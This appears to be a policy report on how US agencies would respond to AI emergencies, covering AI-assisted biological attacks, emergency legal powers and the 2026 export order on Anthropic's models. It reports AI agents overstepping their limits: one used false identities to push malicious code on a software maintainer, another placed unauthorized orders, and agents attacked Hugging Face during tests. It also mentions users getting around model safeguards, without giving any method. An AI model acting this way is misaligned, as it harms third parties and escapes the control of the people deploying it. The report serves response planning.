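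The rate of incidents depends heavily on the test, so it is less reassuring than it looks. In July the British government's AI Security Institute found unauthorized actions against real people or projects in 10 of 122 runs, about 8 percent, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so ordinary products would probably do much better. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the investigators found no resulting harm.

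No outsider had told the agent to do that, so any other copy of the same model might do the same thing when given a similar task. The most useful warning would therefore go to everyone using the model, but an ordinary investigation would concentrate on the organization that the agent had entered.

An agent can also do harm with access that somebody gave it. Eurasia Review gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not place orders. If it places one anyway, its password is genuine and nobody has broken in, so security software may not flag the order. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports a prediction by Craig Porter, an analyst at the research company Gartner, that at least 80 percent of unauthorized AI transactions will come from breaches of company policy or misguided AI behavior, not malicious attacks. Most of those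 cases would be far too small to concern the government, but the prediction suggests that looking for intruders would miss a lot of unauthorized activity.

The other difference is speed. Participants at NIST's workshop warned that agents may act faster than people can respond, and NIST's report concluded that traditional response methods "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, according to MeriTalk. Automatic cut-offs, a familiar security tool, can partly make up for people's slower responses.

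The sceptics are probably right about the first hour, when the best steps are to cancel access, disconnect machines and save the logs, whatever the cause. Their argument is weaker after that, because responders who label the incident an ordinary intrusion may never call the developer, who may be the only one able to stop the other copies.

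## Whether biological and other WMD plans cover AI-enabled attacks

The federal government has a better plan for a biological weapon made with an AI model's help than for most other AI emergencies. The FBI would lead the criminal investigation, and the Department of Health and Human Services would lead the medical response. Both jobs are much the same whether the attacker learned from a chatbot or a textbook. But the plans don't appear to make anyone responsible for finding out how the model helped or for stopping other people from using it in the same way.

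### Who leads

The FBI leads the law enforcement response to weapons of mass destruction (WMD), which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This arrangement goes back at least to the government's *Terrorism Incident Law Enforcement and Investigation Annex* (2004), which relied on Directive 5, the 2003 order that put the attorney general in charge of investigating terrorism.

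The main plan for outbreaks and biological attacks is FEMA's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023). Under the annex, the Department of Health and Human Services leads the public health and medical response, whatever caused the outbreak. If officials suspect an attack, the FBI leads the law enforcement response at the same time.

It may be unclear at first whether an outbreak is natural, so under the annex, officials treat any suspected attack as a real one until the attorney general, acting through the FBI director, determines otherwise. There doesn't appear to be a similar rule for AI incidents.

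The FBI then has several ways to bring the agencies together:

- It holds a threat credibility evaluation, in which experts judge whether the threat is real. No other agency can lead one.
- If the threat is credible, it activates the Weapons of Mass Destruction Strategic Group at its headquarters. Other agencies send specialists, and FEMA runs a unit within the group that plans for the effects on the public.
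- It can run a joint investigation with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the health department's disease control agency. Detectives and disease specialists share what they learn from patients and witnesses.

As in the cyber plan, no single official commands everyone. The health department may set up its own coordination group for the medical response while the FBI pursues the attacker. The main advantage over the cyber plan is that each agency can look up its role in a document written for this kind of emergency.

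The health secretary also has strong powers, several of which don't depend on a presidential declaration:

- Declaring a public health emergency lets the secretary make grants, sign contracts and investigate the disease. An emergency fund is available if Congress has put money in it.
- The secretary can send medicines and equipment from the Strategic National Stockpile, and can help states that ask even without a declaration.
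- The CDC can detain and examine people arriving from abroad or traveling between states if it suspects that they carry certain diseases.
- The Food and Drug Administration can allow doctors to use an unapproved drug or test if there is no adequate approved alternative.
- The secretary can protect the makers of emergency medicines, and the people who give them, from most lawsuits.

These powers concern patients, medicines and money. None of them appears to let the secretary order an AI developer to suspend a customer.

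Leadership is more divided for nuclear and radioactive material. Under FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), the lead agency usually depends on who owned or licensed the material. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would normally lead at a commercial power plant and the Energy Department at its own sites. The FBI would still investigate an attack.

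The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has radiological teams that train with the FBI and help police search for lost or stolen radioactive material, according to NNSA (2026). After a release, they measure the contamination and advise officials on how to protect the public. In January 2025, NNSA, the FBI and the military practiced collecting evidence after a nuclear attack, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Pentagon, NNSA and FBI do presidential nuclear exercise* (2025).

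An AI model would probably change a nuclear emergency less than a biological one. The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which a model can't supply.

### What reorganization did to the coordinating offices

Congress created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy after COVID-19. By law, it advises the president, helps clarify which agency does what, and runs drills. According to Akash Wasil's article *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* in Georgetown Security Studies Review, the office's duties cover pandemics and "other biological threats", so they would include a biological attack planned with an AI model's help.

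The office emptied in the summer of 2025, when its head resigned and the remaining Biden-era staff left. The White House then had no senior official for pandemic preparedness, biosecurity or biodefense, according to Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*. The office stayed empty until Sara Brenner, a deputy commissioner at the Food and Drug Administration, took over in July 2026.

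Reports differ on how many people now work in the White House's pandemic preparedness office. SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026) reports two, down from 15 in 2024. The New Republic's *Trump’s Pandemic Preparedness Team Is Just One Person* counts only Brenner, but adds that Rachel Idowu, the director of bioresponse at the National Security Council, will manage the response to pandemic threats with her, which may explain the difference. A former adviser to the office said both women were experienced and capable but needed a full staff.

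KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists Brenner as the office's director and the post of global health security coordinator as vacant. With so few people, the White House could settle a dispute between the FBI and the health department, but it would struggle to track an outbreak and an AI investigation at the same time for weeks.

These officials would also be working from an old strategy. President Biden issued the latest National Biodefense Strategy in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and Trump doesn't appear to have replaced it. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* urged Trump to restore the White House's biodefense capacity and update the national strategies.

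The Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office runs BioWatch, which samples the air in more than 30 cities for a short list of dangerous germs. The administration's 2026 budget proposed closing the office and spreading its work across the department. It is unclear how much of that has happened. The 2023 annex still relies on the office, so state officials could find that the people it lists have moved.

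In March 2025 the health department announced that it would fold its emergency preparedness agency, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), into the CDC, but KFF still lists the agency separately. ASPR also maintains the department's response plan (HHS 2024), which was updated in March 2026. The plan covers "technological" disasters, including failures of human-made systems, so it could apply if an AI system harmed patients even when no germ was involved.

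### A pathogen released with a model's help

Suppose a man in Denver with some laboratory training spends three months asking a commercial AI model about a dangerous pathogen. He gets around the model's safeguards, makes a small amount of the pathogen at home and releases it at an indoor concert.

Nobody notices the outbreak for several days. Then patients with similar symptoms arrive at different hospitals, and some doctors suspect flu. A deliberate outbreak can be mistaken for an accident. In 1984 members of a religious group in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Health officials initially blamed food handlers, and investigators confirmed the attack only about a year later.

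Today the government has more ways to catch it:

- A state laboratory might identify the pathogen and tell the CDC.
- Disease surveillance might show an odd cluster of cases.
- BioWatch might detect the germ if it was on the list and a sampler was nearby. Officials would then hold a federal call within two hours of confirming the result.

The health department can send medicines and staff as soon as Colorado asks. CDC investigators ask patients where they have been, and the patients repeatedly mention the concert. FBI agents look at ticket sales, security video and purchases of laboratory equipment. FEMA can activate its support functions without waiting for a disaster declaration. The White House communications director coordinates what the government tells the public. Nobody seems to have that job for AI emergencies in general.

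On the ninth day, agents search the man's home and find his equipment and a laptop containing his AI conversations. The table compares what the plans cover before and after that discovery.

| Task | Who would probably do it | Do the plans cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spot the outbreak | Doctors, state laboratories, CDC | Yes |
| Treat patients and protect others | Health department, state and hospitals | Yes |
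| Find the attacker | FBI with CDC | Yes |
| Work out what the model contributed | FBI, perhaps with CAISI or the national laboratories | Only as part of the general investigation |
| Obtain the developer's records | FBI, through a court | Not specifically; ordinary criminal law covers it |
| Stop the attacker or others from using the model this way | Developer | Apparently not |
| Warn other developers | Nobody in particular | Apparently not |

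### What the plans leave out

The FBI probably wouldn't need a special plan to find out how an attacker had used an AI model. After a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, police searched his devices and announced within a week that he had used ChatGPT to ask about explosives. But that case had one dead suspect and an obvious crime scene. During an outbreak, investigators would need to see the model's answers much sooner.

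The conversations could matter to doctors as well as prosecutors. If the model had advised the man on making the pathogen resistant to a drug, hospitals would need to stop relying on that drug. The biological annex already tells law enforcement to share intelligence about drug resistance with health officials, and it lists signs that health officials should report to the police, such as stolen antibiotics or a home laboratory. An AI developer's records could fit under the annex's more general headings, but FEMA doesn't seem to have mentioned them, so a busy agent might not think to ask for them.

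As it could after a theft of weights, the FBI could have the developer preserve the man's records while it sought a warrant. If the man had run an open-weight model on his own computer, the only records would be on that computer. If he had used a foreign company's service, the FBI would depend on that company or its government for the records.

Understanding the records takes other skills. Disease specialists could judge whether the advice was correct, and CAISI's testers could check whether the model gives other people the same help. Horizon notes that CAISI's mandate includes testing biological capabilities and that the Energy Department's three weapons laboratories have deep expertise in all these kinds of weapons. The strategic group can include specialists from any department, so the FBI could invite these experts. The annex's examples of members don't include CAISI or any AI company.

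Cutting off the suspect's access is easy because he is in custody, but dealing with the method he used to get around the safeguards is harder. If he had posted it online, the developer would have to fix the model, withdraw it or block some subjects entirely, which would also affect legitimate researchers. The health department would have the best idea of the danger, but it has no clear role in the developer's choice.

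The same method might work on other companies' models. The leading developers can already warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses. But the forum doesn't include every developer, and the first company might not warn the others if the FBI asked it to keep quiet to protect the investigation. Somebody would have to weigh the investigation against the risk of a second attack. The strategic group could sensibly do that if one of its members knew whom to call at each company.

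### When a developer sees the warning first

In a better outcome, the developer notices the man during his three months of questions. Its monitoring software flags his account, and a staff specialist concludes that he is probably trying to make a weapon.

No federal law written for AI appears to require the company to tell anyone, and since nobody has been hurt, state reporting laws probably wouldn't apply either. OpenAI said in 2025 that it may notify law enforcement in egregious cases, which leaves the decision to its own staff. These decisions are hard. OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia in June 2025 over violent content. It considered telling the police but decided the case didn't meet its threshold. The user carried out a mass shooting in February 2026.

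If the company decides to call, the FBI is the right choice. It has a WMD coordinator in each field office, whose job includes knowing local laboratories and universities. The health department already advises companies that sell synthetic DNA to contact that coordinator about suspicious orders. AI developers don't seem to have equivalent federal guidance. A company might therefore call a general tip line or CAISI, which it knows better than the FBI but which cannot investigate.

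Once it has the call, the FBI can do a great deal:

1. It can get the records quickly. Federal law lets communications companies disclose messages without a warrant if they believe in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. The law was written with email and phone companies in mind, but if it doesn't cover chatbots, a developer may have even more freedom to share.
2. It can hold a credibility evaluation with scientists who know whether the man's plan could work.
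3. It can interview him, watch him, or ask a judge for a warrant to search his home.
4. It can arrest him if there is enough evidence. Trying to make a biological weapon is a federal crime that carries up to life in prison, but prosecutors would need more than alarming questions.

Once the FBI finds the threat credible, the annex also allows other agencies to move medicines and staff closer before anybody falls ill.

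The developer and the FBI might disagree over whether to close the man's account. The developer would want to close it immediately, since every answer could help him. Agents might want to keep it open for a few days to learn where he works and whether he has partners. Closing it could also push him to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The plans don't seem to address this, though a prosecutor and the developer's lawyers could probably agree on a compromise, such as leaving the account open but blocking useful answers.

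The scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote is worse because the company publishes the model's weights, so it cannot stop misuse by closing an account. Its scientists disagree over whether the safeguards are strong enough, and the executives side with those who think they are. Within months of publication, somebody finds a cheap way around the safeguards. Officials in the scenario have heard several briefings on AI and such weapons and take the danger seriously, but few know what the government should do about it. The paper's recommendations are again preventive, and here include limits on publishing the most dangerous models.

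Wasil's article on the pandemic office describes a related problem. If government scientists found that a new model could help create a novel weapon, nobody would yet have committed a crime and there would be no patients to treat, so the FBI and the health department could both reasonably think that someone else was responsible for responding.

### How much AI helps

The best experiment on novices found that AI assistance had little effect on their performance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from genetic material.

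In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

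The trial is reassuring about beginners using 2025 models, because most of them failed with or without AI. It is weaker evidence about the man in Denver, who already had some training. So few people finished the whole sequence that the trial could not have detected a modest effect on the completion rate, and newer models are much more capable. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial using 2026 models.

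Developers' tests have produced more worrying results, though mostly on written tasks. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a small trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those written with only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out a serious risk. But Hong and colleagues' results suggest that much of the difficulty comes after planning, in the laboratory.

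By 2026 the concern had moved toward skilled attackers. In the June system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was judging its own product, and outsiders can't easily check its conclusions because the details would be dangerous to publish.

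Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects a sudden advance in biology like the one Mythos brought in hacking, according to Horizon, though many others are skeptical. The government's new classified benchmark would give little warning of such an advance because it measures only hacking ability. A model that was excellent at biology but ordinary at hacking might never become a "covered frontier model".

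### Whether the existing plans are enough

The case for leaving the plans alone is fairly strong. Stopping an outbreak depends on laboratories, medicines and hospitals, and extra money would probably save more lives there than in a new AI plan. The biological annex already covers engineered pathogens and notes that advances in technology can make these weapons easier to obtain. Attackers have always done their research in different ways, and the FBI doesn't need a separate plan for each one.

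Unlike a library, an AI model answers follow-up questions, and its developer can look up who else has asked them and change what the model tells the next person. The developer could therefore provide evidence and help prevent another attack, so investigators should call it on the first day. Under the current plans, they would probably call it only after finding a suspect's laptop.

The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) similarly recommends bringing private companies, including social media companies, more fully into plans and exercises for responding to nuclear attacks, because the government's own capabilities are limited. AI developers would be a natural addition.

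A short addendum on AI to the biological annex could close the gap. It could list a contact at each developer, add CAISI to the strategic group and settle who warns other companies. FEMA has already added to the annex this way. When it published the annex in 2023, it left a blank section for toxins, the poisons that living things produce, which it later filled with the *Biologically Derived Toxins Addendum to the Biological Incident Annex* (2025).

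Staffing is a harder problem. The law that created the pandemic office gave it a clear mandate to sort out roles before an emergency, but the office had no staff for about a year.

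## Emergency powers that could be used

Several laws give the president or a cabinet secretary extra powers in a crisis. In an AI emergency, these laws would let officials spend money, send staff, freeze a thief's assets and restrict foreign access to a model. None clearly lets an official order an American company to switch off a model for its American users. The Commerce Department came close in June 2026, when it restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models and the company shut them down for everyone.

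### Money and staff

The Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law, covers emergencies and major disasters. An "emergency" is any occasion on which the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property or "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe". A hospital shutdown caused by an AI agent would easily qualify. A "major disaster", which brings much more aid, must be a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion.

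The difference between an emergency and a major disaster decided how much help Flint, Michigan, got when lead contaminated its drinking water. In January 2016 President Obama declared an emergency there, but his administration refused to declare a major disaster because the contamination didn't meet the definition. Presidents have some room to stretch that definition, as Trump did in 2020 when he declared major disasters in all 50 states over COVID-19. An outage caused by an AI system would be more like Flint's water contamination than the pandemic.

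A governor usually has to ask for an emergency declaration under the Stafford Act. The president can declare an emergency without a request if the federal government has the main responsibility for the response, as President Clinton did after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. FEMA can then pay for help, and the president can direct other federal agencies to provide it. The Act doesn't give anyone power over an AI developer, a cloud company or a foreign thief.

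The Homeland Security Secretary has a similar power for cyberattacks under a 2021 law. After consulting the National Cyber Director, the Secretary can declare a significant cyber incident if one has happened or is about to and ordinary resources are unlikely to be enough. The declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the Secretary can renew it. It opens a fund that pays for technical help to victims, including private companies. Congress set aside $100 million for the fund over five years. No secretary appears to have used the power, which is due to expire in 2028.

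The 2021 law covers events that endanger computers or data "without lawful authority". An agent using a stolen password would qualify. In the invented outage in Ohio, Indiana and Kentucky, the agents used passwords that the contractor had given them, so the Secretary's lawyers might hesitate to apply it. Like the Stafford Act, the law doesn't let the Secretary order a company to do anything.

### National emergencies and foreign threats

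The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out how a president can use emergency powers in other laws. The president declares an emergency, names the laws to be used and must renew the declaration every year to keep it in force. Congress didn't define a national emergency, so the president decides what counts as one.

The most important of those other laws is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It lets the president block dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, but only if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US security, foreign policy or the US economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad.

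The Treasury's sanctions powers suit a theft of model weights well. The Treasury can freeze assets while it is still investigating, so it could cut off a foreign buyer's American bank accounts and cloud services within days. President Obama declared a national emergency over foreign hacking in 2015, and later presidents have renewed it, so the Treasury wouldn't need a new declaration.

IEEPA is poorly suited to a loss of control because it is meant for foreign threats, and an American company's model that escaped by accident would be a domestic one. Government lawyers could point to the company's foreign customers or investors, but the Berman Amendment is another obstacle. It bars presidents from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on it in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an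 Export?* argues that a model and its answers may also count as informational materials.

The Supreme Court also narrowed IEEPA in February 2026, ruling 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it doesn't allow the president to impose tariffs. The president can still use the law to block transactions, the power that matters after a theft. But because the Court held that the word "regulate" doesn't cover tariffs, it is unlikely to read the law as letting the president shut off an American product for American users.

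### Communications networks and the power grid

Section 706 of the Communications Act is the closest federal law comes to a power to shut down networks. If the president proclaims "a state or threat of war" involving the United States, the government can close or take over any wire communication facility, but must compensate the owner. Congress added this power in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor. A separate part of the section covers radio and applies in any national emergency, but it would be of little use against software in a data center.

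Internet providers almost certainly run facilities for wire communication. Cloud companies are a harder case, though a government lawyer would rely on the Act's definition, which includes services "incidental to" sending messages. The requirement of war is the bigger problem. An attack on power stations by a foreign military using a stolen American model might meet it, but an accident in a California laboratory would not.

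Once the president declares a grid security emergency, such as a cyberattack, the Energy Secretary can give emergency orders to utilities and grid operators. The orders must protect or restore the grid's reliability. If an AI agent were attacking power plants, officials could argue that cutting electricity to the data center running it would serve that purpose. The argument would be much weaker if the agent were attacking hospitals instead.

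### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, is mainly a way for the government to make companies supply things. Title I lets the president require businesses to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other customers' orders, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The president must consider this necessary for national defense. Congress has broadened the meaning of national defense to include natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other national emergencies, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* explains.

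In an AI emergency, the president could use the Defense Production Act to give CISA priority access to cloud computing or to require a security company to send its engineers to hospitals first. The president has delegated this power to several departments, and Commerce would probably handle orders to AI and cloud companies. The Act could not be used against a foreign thief.

It is more doubtful that the Act could be used to stop a model. The president may also "allocate" materials, services and facilities. Under Commerce's regulations, an allocation directive can require a company to stop producing something or to stop using certain facilities, which looks a lot like a shutdown order. However, Congress wrote the allocation power for shortages, and the president may not control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without finding that it is scarce and essential to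 defense. A dangerous model would not be scarce in this sense, since the government would want less of it.

The original Act also let the president take private property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

The rest of the Act seems to be in force, though perhaps not for long. Most of its powers lapsed in October and November 2025, and after two extensions they were due to end again on 30 September 2026. Trump signed a stopgap funding law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The text prepared by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in August included a section extending the Act, and the surrounding sections ran to 11 December.

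In early December the government was acting as if the power was in force. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule due for publication on 4 December, sets out how that department will use it for energy supplies. Congress could extend the Act again in the next stopgap funding bill. The White House budget office was already preparing for one lasting until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). A bill pending in the House would extend the Act for five years.

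A few provisions of the Defense Production Act have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One lets competing companies make agreements at the government's request, with protection from antitrust law. FEMA used it in 2020 for medical supplies. AI developers could use such an agreement to warn each other and pause similar models together. FEMA's agreement took months to set up, so the companies would have to negotiate theirs before an emergency.

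### How Commerce used export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Mythos 5, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and Fable 5, its public version with safeguards. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a license to export either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Commerce counted remote use of the models as an export.

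Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. They were down by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

The two sides gave very different accounts of the reason for the order. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces it to an Amazon researcher who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem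 or withdraw the model.

Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the trick was to ask the model to read code and fix its flaws. The demonstration had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Reports that officials feared a China-linked group would gain access relied on anonymous sources. The government published neither its evidence nor the letter, but Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June.

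Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a license and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The partners included organizations that defend critical infrastructure, which had spent two weeks without one of the best tools for finding flaws in their own systems.

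Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July with temporary limits on use. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

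The order shows how quickly a federal letter can work when a company hosts its own model and is willing to comply. It is less useful for judging how the government could respond to a loss of control. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they were running inside OpenAI's own tests, which a rule about foreign users would not have stopped. No one had planned for Commerce to play this role, either. Horizon points out that the department's export-control bureau had no task in either of the two AI directives Trump signed in June.

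### Whether the export order was legal

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company, without a public rulemaking, that it needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. This letter was new in that it applied to every foreigner in the world and to a model that had not been under export controls.

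Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- An existing regulation lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The first ground is stronger, because the Act gives informing a company that it needs a license as an example of an interim control. But Congress meant these controls for technologies that agencies have identified together after inviting public comment, and Commerce doesn't appear to have followed that process for these models. The second ground could justify blocking Chinese or Russian users. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis to worry about foreign spies, but found no precedent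 for using this regulation against people from every country.

The harder question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never receives the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that advice was still on its website in June. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

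Commerce has two reasonable replies. Rozenshtein points out that export law covers "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items, so answers that helped someone build a cyber weapon might count. A foreign company could also copy much of a model's ability through distillation, a practice Anthropic itself has complained about. Harvard Law Review casts doubt on both arguments. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, without singling out dangerous answers, and under Commerce's own rules, the mere possibility of extracting a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

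On balance, the critics have the better reading of the regulations. The order would have been much easier to defend if it had covered only the weights, or only users in a few countries. No court appears to have ruled on it before Lutnick withdrew it. Judges have less power than usual to review such orders, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. A company would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. If it ignored the letter in the meantime, it would risk heavy fines and prison terms for its executives.

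### Warrants, seizures and injunctions

A federal judge can give orders to a US developer or cloud provider within hours. To get a warrant, investigators need probable cause to believe that the computers hold evidence of a crime or were used to commit one. That is easy to show after a theft. If a terrorist was using a model to plan an attack, agents could seize the rented servers running it.

An accident is harder to prosecute because computer crime law generally punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers and no person meant it to, prosecutors might struggle to identify a crime. They could point to executives who kept the agent running after learning what it was doing, but a cooperative company would have stopped it by then.

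The government can also ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. In 1895, in *In re Debs*, the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against a railroad strike that was blocking the mail and interstate trade, although no statute specifically allowed it. An AI agent disrupting payments across several states would be comparable. Courts seldom rely on this old precedent now, but it may be the best legal route to a compulsory shutdown after an accident. A judge could issue a temporary order the same day, perhaps before the company could reply.

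In 2016 the Justice Department tried to use another old law, the All Writs Act of 1789, to make Apple write software that would unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. A magistrate judge in California granted the order, a judge in New York refused a similar request, and the FBI dropped the California case after finding another way into the phone. An order to switch off an AI system would burden a company less than an order to write new software.

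US courts cannot compel a thief in Beijing to do anything, but a warrant can cover any servers the thief rents in the United States.

### Constitutional limits

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do this. The Defense Production Act then let presidents take property, but the government had called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for the crisis which was at hand". Officials facing a runaway AI system would be tempted to make the same complaint.

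Lawyers mostly rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Congress has considered creating a power to shut down AI systems but hasn't done so, which would probably put a shutdown order in the middle group. Jackson thought the urgency of events would matter a great deal there. A president stopping an attack in progress would be in a far better position than Truman, who had two months of argument ahead of him and other laws he could have used.

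Three amendments to the Constitution would also limit an order, even one that Congress had authorized:

- The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to stop publication in advance. Courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, so a developer about to publish its weights could claim this protection. In 1979 a judge did block a magazine article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. It is unsettled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that they are.
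- The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant to search a company's servers. Officers can go ahead without one if lives are in immediate danger, which would cover the first hours of a serious emergency but not weeks of monitoring.
- The Fifth Amendment requires due process, and compensation when the government takes property. Neither rule would prevent a quick shutdown. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to destroy food it believed was rotten and hold the hearing afterwards. In 1952 it ruled that oil companies were owed nothing for depots that the army had blown up in Manila to keep them from the Japanese.

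The amendments would mostly affect how long an order could last and how much the government had to explain. The lack of a clear statute is the bigger obstacle.

### The worry about abuse

Critics of the June order suspected that the government was punishing a company it disliked. In February the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the military's use of its models. During that dispute, according to press reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company drop its restrictions. Hegseth celebrated when Commerce acted in June. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities, and Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's.

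None of this proves a bad motive. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power, so it had little reason to invent a problem. But Lutnick sent the letter privately, and it didn't explain the danger, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the reason for it was a real emergency or a grudge.

Government requests are even harder to check than letters. At the government's request, OpenAI agreed in June to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The limit may have been a sensible precaution, but when a company complies voluntarily, courts have no order to review.

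Emergency powers also tend to expand in use and stay in force. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues from a free-market position that presidents of both parties have turned a law for wartime production into a general tool for intervening in the economy. In October the administration used the law to try to lower fuel prices. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in effect. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 over the border wall.

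Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, as long as the process is written into law, transparent and based on technical facts. This position is more useful than opposing the power outright, because officials facing a real emergency will use whatever law they can find. Rozenshtein reaches a similar conclusion and wants Congress to write the standards.

### Which powers fit which emergency

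The table leaves out the public health powers that would apply to an outbreak.

| Power | Who decides | Stolen weights | Large-scale incident | Loss of control | Can it compel a US company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford Act emergency | President, usually after a governor asks | Hardly any use | Strong, for relief | Pays for the damage only | No |
| Cyber incident declaration | Homeland Security Secretary | Some help for the victim | Useful if computers are affected | Useful if the agent had no right of access | No |
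| IEEPA | President, through the Treasury or Commerce | Strong against foreign buyers | Only if the threat is foreign | Weak | Yes, over dealings with foreigners |
| Section 706 | President | Only with a threat of war | Only with a threat of war | Very weak | Yes, if it runs a wire communication facility |
| Grid emergency orders | President, then the Energy Secretary | None | Useful if the grid is under attack | Weak unless the grid is at risk | Utilities and grid operators |
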